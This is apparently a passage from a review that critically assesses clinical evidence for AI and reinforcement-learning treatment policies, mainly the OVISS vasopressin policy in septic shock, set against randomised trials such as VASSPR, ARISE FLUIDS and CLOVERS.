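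This trial has the control group that the RL-DITR study lacked, but it answers only part of the safety question. It enrolled only patients who had received diabetes treatment in the previous three months and whose long-term glucose levels were within a set range. Five days on a ward can't show how well the system works over months of exercise, illness and irregular meals at home. The trial found no significant difference in adverse events, but only 75 patients used the system. Even if none of them had a particular harm, the true risk of that harm could still be as high as 4%.

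The trial's abstract describes the system as artificial intelligence but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The result therefore supports computer-assisted insulin dosing in hospital but isn't clear evidence for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### OVISS and agreement with the policy

The evidence for learned policies in sepsis comes mainly from patient records. Doctors often give vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels, when noradrenaline alone doesn't raise blood pressure enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. The study then tested the policy on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

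The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, while doctors had given it to 31%. The researchers then checked, hour by hour, whether doctors' actions had matched the policy's recommendations. After adjustment for recorded differences, agreement with the policy was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

In a trial that randomises treatment, chance determines whether a patient's treatment agrees with a policy. In OVISS, the doctors' decisions determined it, so agreement could be a sign of good care in general. Suppose vasopressin has no effect on survival, and half of the patients have attentive teams who quickly give the right antibiotics and treat the source of infection. Their treatment agrees with the policy 70% of the time, and 35% of them die. The other teams agree with the policy 30% of the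 time, and 48% of their patients die. The death rates are then

$$\text{agreement: } 0.7 \times 35\% + 0.3 \times 48\% = 38.9\%,$$

$$\text{disagreement: } 0.3 \times 35\% + 0.7 \times 48\% = 44.1\%.$$

This gives an odds ratio of 0.81 for a drug that does nothing.

The example is simpler than the study, which adjusted for organ failure, lactate and other recorded measurements. But Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not include the source of infection or the time doctors took to control it. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add antibiotics and bacterial culture results to the list of relevant factors it lacked. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that earlier vasopressin might reflect closer monitoring, which they present as one way the policy could improve outcomes. If closer monitoring is what helped, a less attentive team would gain little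 by starting vasopressin earlier.

The study's own tests offer limited reassurance. Its E-value was 1.46, so a fairly modest hidden factor could explain the result. The same conversion for the end of the interval nearest to no effect gives about 1.27. One negative control compared deaths in odd-numbered and even-numbered hours. A very ill patient is no more likely to die in an odd hour than in an even one, so this test could not have detected hidden differences in how ill patients were.

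The association also depended on analytical choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour time steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. The original reward is questionable too. The Bottom Line notes that it gave one point for each hour survived and took away 20 for death. Counting only those two terms, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44.

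Earlier trials make a large benefit less likely. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which put the risk of death at 0.95 times that in the comparison group (0.87 to 1.04). One of the largest trials, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of about 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. The OVISS policy would have started it at a median of 0.20.

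*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, notes that VANISH and another large trial found no survival benefit. It still treats OVISS as support for earlier vasopressin, partly because another study of patient records had reached a similar conclusion. That study used the Boston hospital database, which also supplied some of the OVISS test patients, so the two results are not fully independent.

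### A trial of earlier vasopressin

VASSPR, a sepsis trial planned by Peltan and colleagues, tested a simpler version of the same idea. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated each month between two rules for starting vasopressin, with the first rule chosen at random for each hospital. Under one rule, nurses started it when the combined dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, and under the other, when it reached 0.4. Clinicians could depart from the rule for individual patients.

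The resulting doses were close to those in OVISS. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) gives the VASSPR figures:

| | OVISS policy | OVISS doctors | VASSPR, low threshold | VASSPR, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given vasopressin | 87% (recommended) | 31% | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median dose of noradrenaline or equivalent before vasopressin | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

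The VASSPR percentages cover only the patients whose treatment was likely to depend on the threshold. Among all 3,959 patients, 31.8% died within 28 days under the low threshold and 33.0% under the high one. The trial did not show that starting vasopressin earlier reduces deaths. Assuming groups of about equal size and ignoring clustering, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 4 percentage points fewer deaths under the low threshold to 2 points more. Europa Press' *Sepsis* reports that cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with earlier vasopressin.

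OVISS had also linked agreement with the policy to less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. In VASSPR, the median number of days without this treatment was the same under both thresholds. However, most patients in both studies never needed it, so the medians could be equal even if the thresholds had different effects.

VASSPR tested a related rule, not the OVISS policy. The policy also uses organ failure, lactate and the time since shock began, so it might time vasopressin better than a fixed threshold does. In the group it was likely to affect, the low threshold raised the share of patients given vasopressin by only about 25 percentage points, which would dilute any benefit. Even so, the OVISS policy recommends the drug for almost everyone and at similar doses of noradrenaline. If earlier vasopressin saved as many lives as the OVISS odds ratio suggests,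 VASSPR should probably have found a larger difference.

The comparison within OVISS doesn't show whether the policy's complexity adds anything. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the policy with three simple rules, including one that starts vasopressin only when noradrenaline reaches 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues consider these rules clinically irrelevant and suggest 0.25 as a better threshold. A policy that beats a rule for starting vasopressin very late may not beat one for starting it early.

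Further results from VASSPR could help explain the disagreement. Peltan and colleagues planned to check whether the effect of the threshold depends on the source of infection, which is one of the factors missing from the OVISS model.

### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended giving less fluid and using vasopressors more often than doctors did. Two large trials have tested a similar strategy in the first 24 hours of treatment.

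Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran ARISE FLUIDS in 51 emergency departments and analysed 963 patients with septic shock. One group received vasopressors immediately and less fluid, and the other received more fluid, with vasopressors only if needed.

| | Less fluid, early vasopressors | More fluid, later vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Received vasopressors within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
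| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 76.5% | 67.8% |

The relative risk of death was 1.14, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.54, so the result is compatible with either a moderate benefit or a serious harm. Staff reported fluid in the lungs less often with early vasopressors, but they knew which treatment each patient was getting, which may have affected their reports. More patients in the early vasopressor group also went to intensive care, which matters in a hospital short of beds.

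The CLOVERS trial (2023) produced a larger difference in fluid between its groups, about 2.1 litres over 24 hours, and also found no reduction in deaths. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed both trials alongside observational studies. Four of the observational studies linked earlier vasopressors to fewer deaths, three found no association and one linked them to more deaths. The reviewers rated this evidence as very uncertain, partly because doctors tend to give vasopressors soonest to the sickest patients.

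Neither trial tested the AI Clinician. Both applied one strategy to a whole group on arrival at hospital, while the AI Clinician recommends different doses for different patients during up to three days of intensive care. ARISE FLUIDS also excluded patients with existing conditions that limited how much fluid they could have, such as heart failure, who might benefit most from a policy that accounted for those conditions. Hamadtalla and colleagues found signs that early vasopressors help patients whose blood vessels have lost most of their tone. The AI Clinician's advice could therefore help some patients even if it offers no advantage on average. But the two trials do not support the idea that less fluid and more vasopressor will generally save lives.

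A direct trial would have to compare a learned policy with both a good simple rule and usual care. If the OVISS policy reduced mortality by one percentage point compared with VASSPR's low threshold, detecting that reduction with 80% power would take about 34,000 patients per group, or 17 times as many in total as VASSPR enrolled.

A cheaper first step would be to score the policy on the VASSPR data. Analysts could find which threshold was closer to the policy's advice for each patient, then compare patients whose hospital was using that threshold with those whose hospital was using the other. They would have to group patients by their hospital's threshold at the time rather than by the treatment they received, because clinicians could depart from the threshold for unrecorded reasons.
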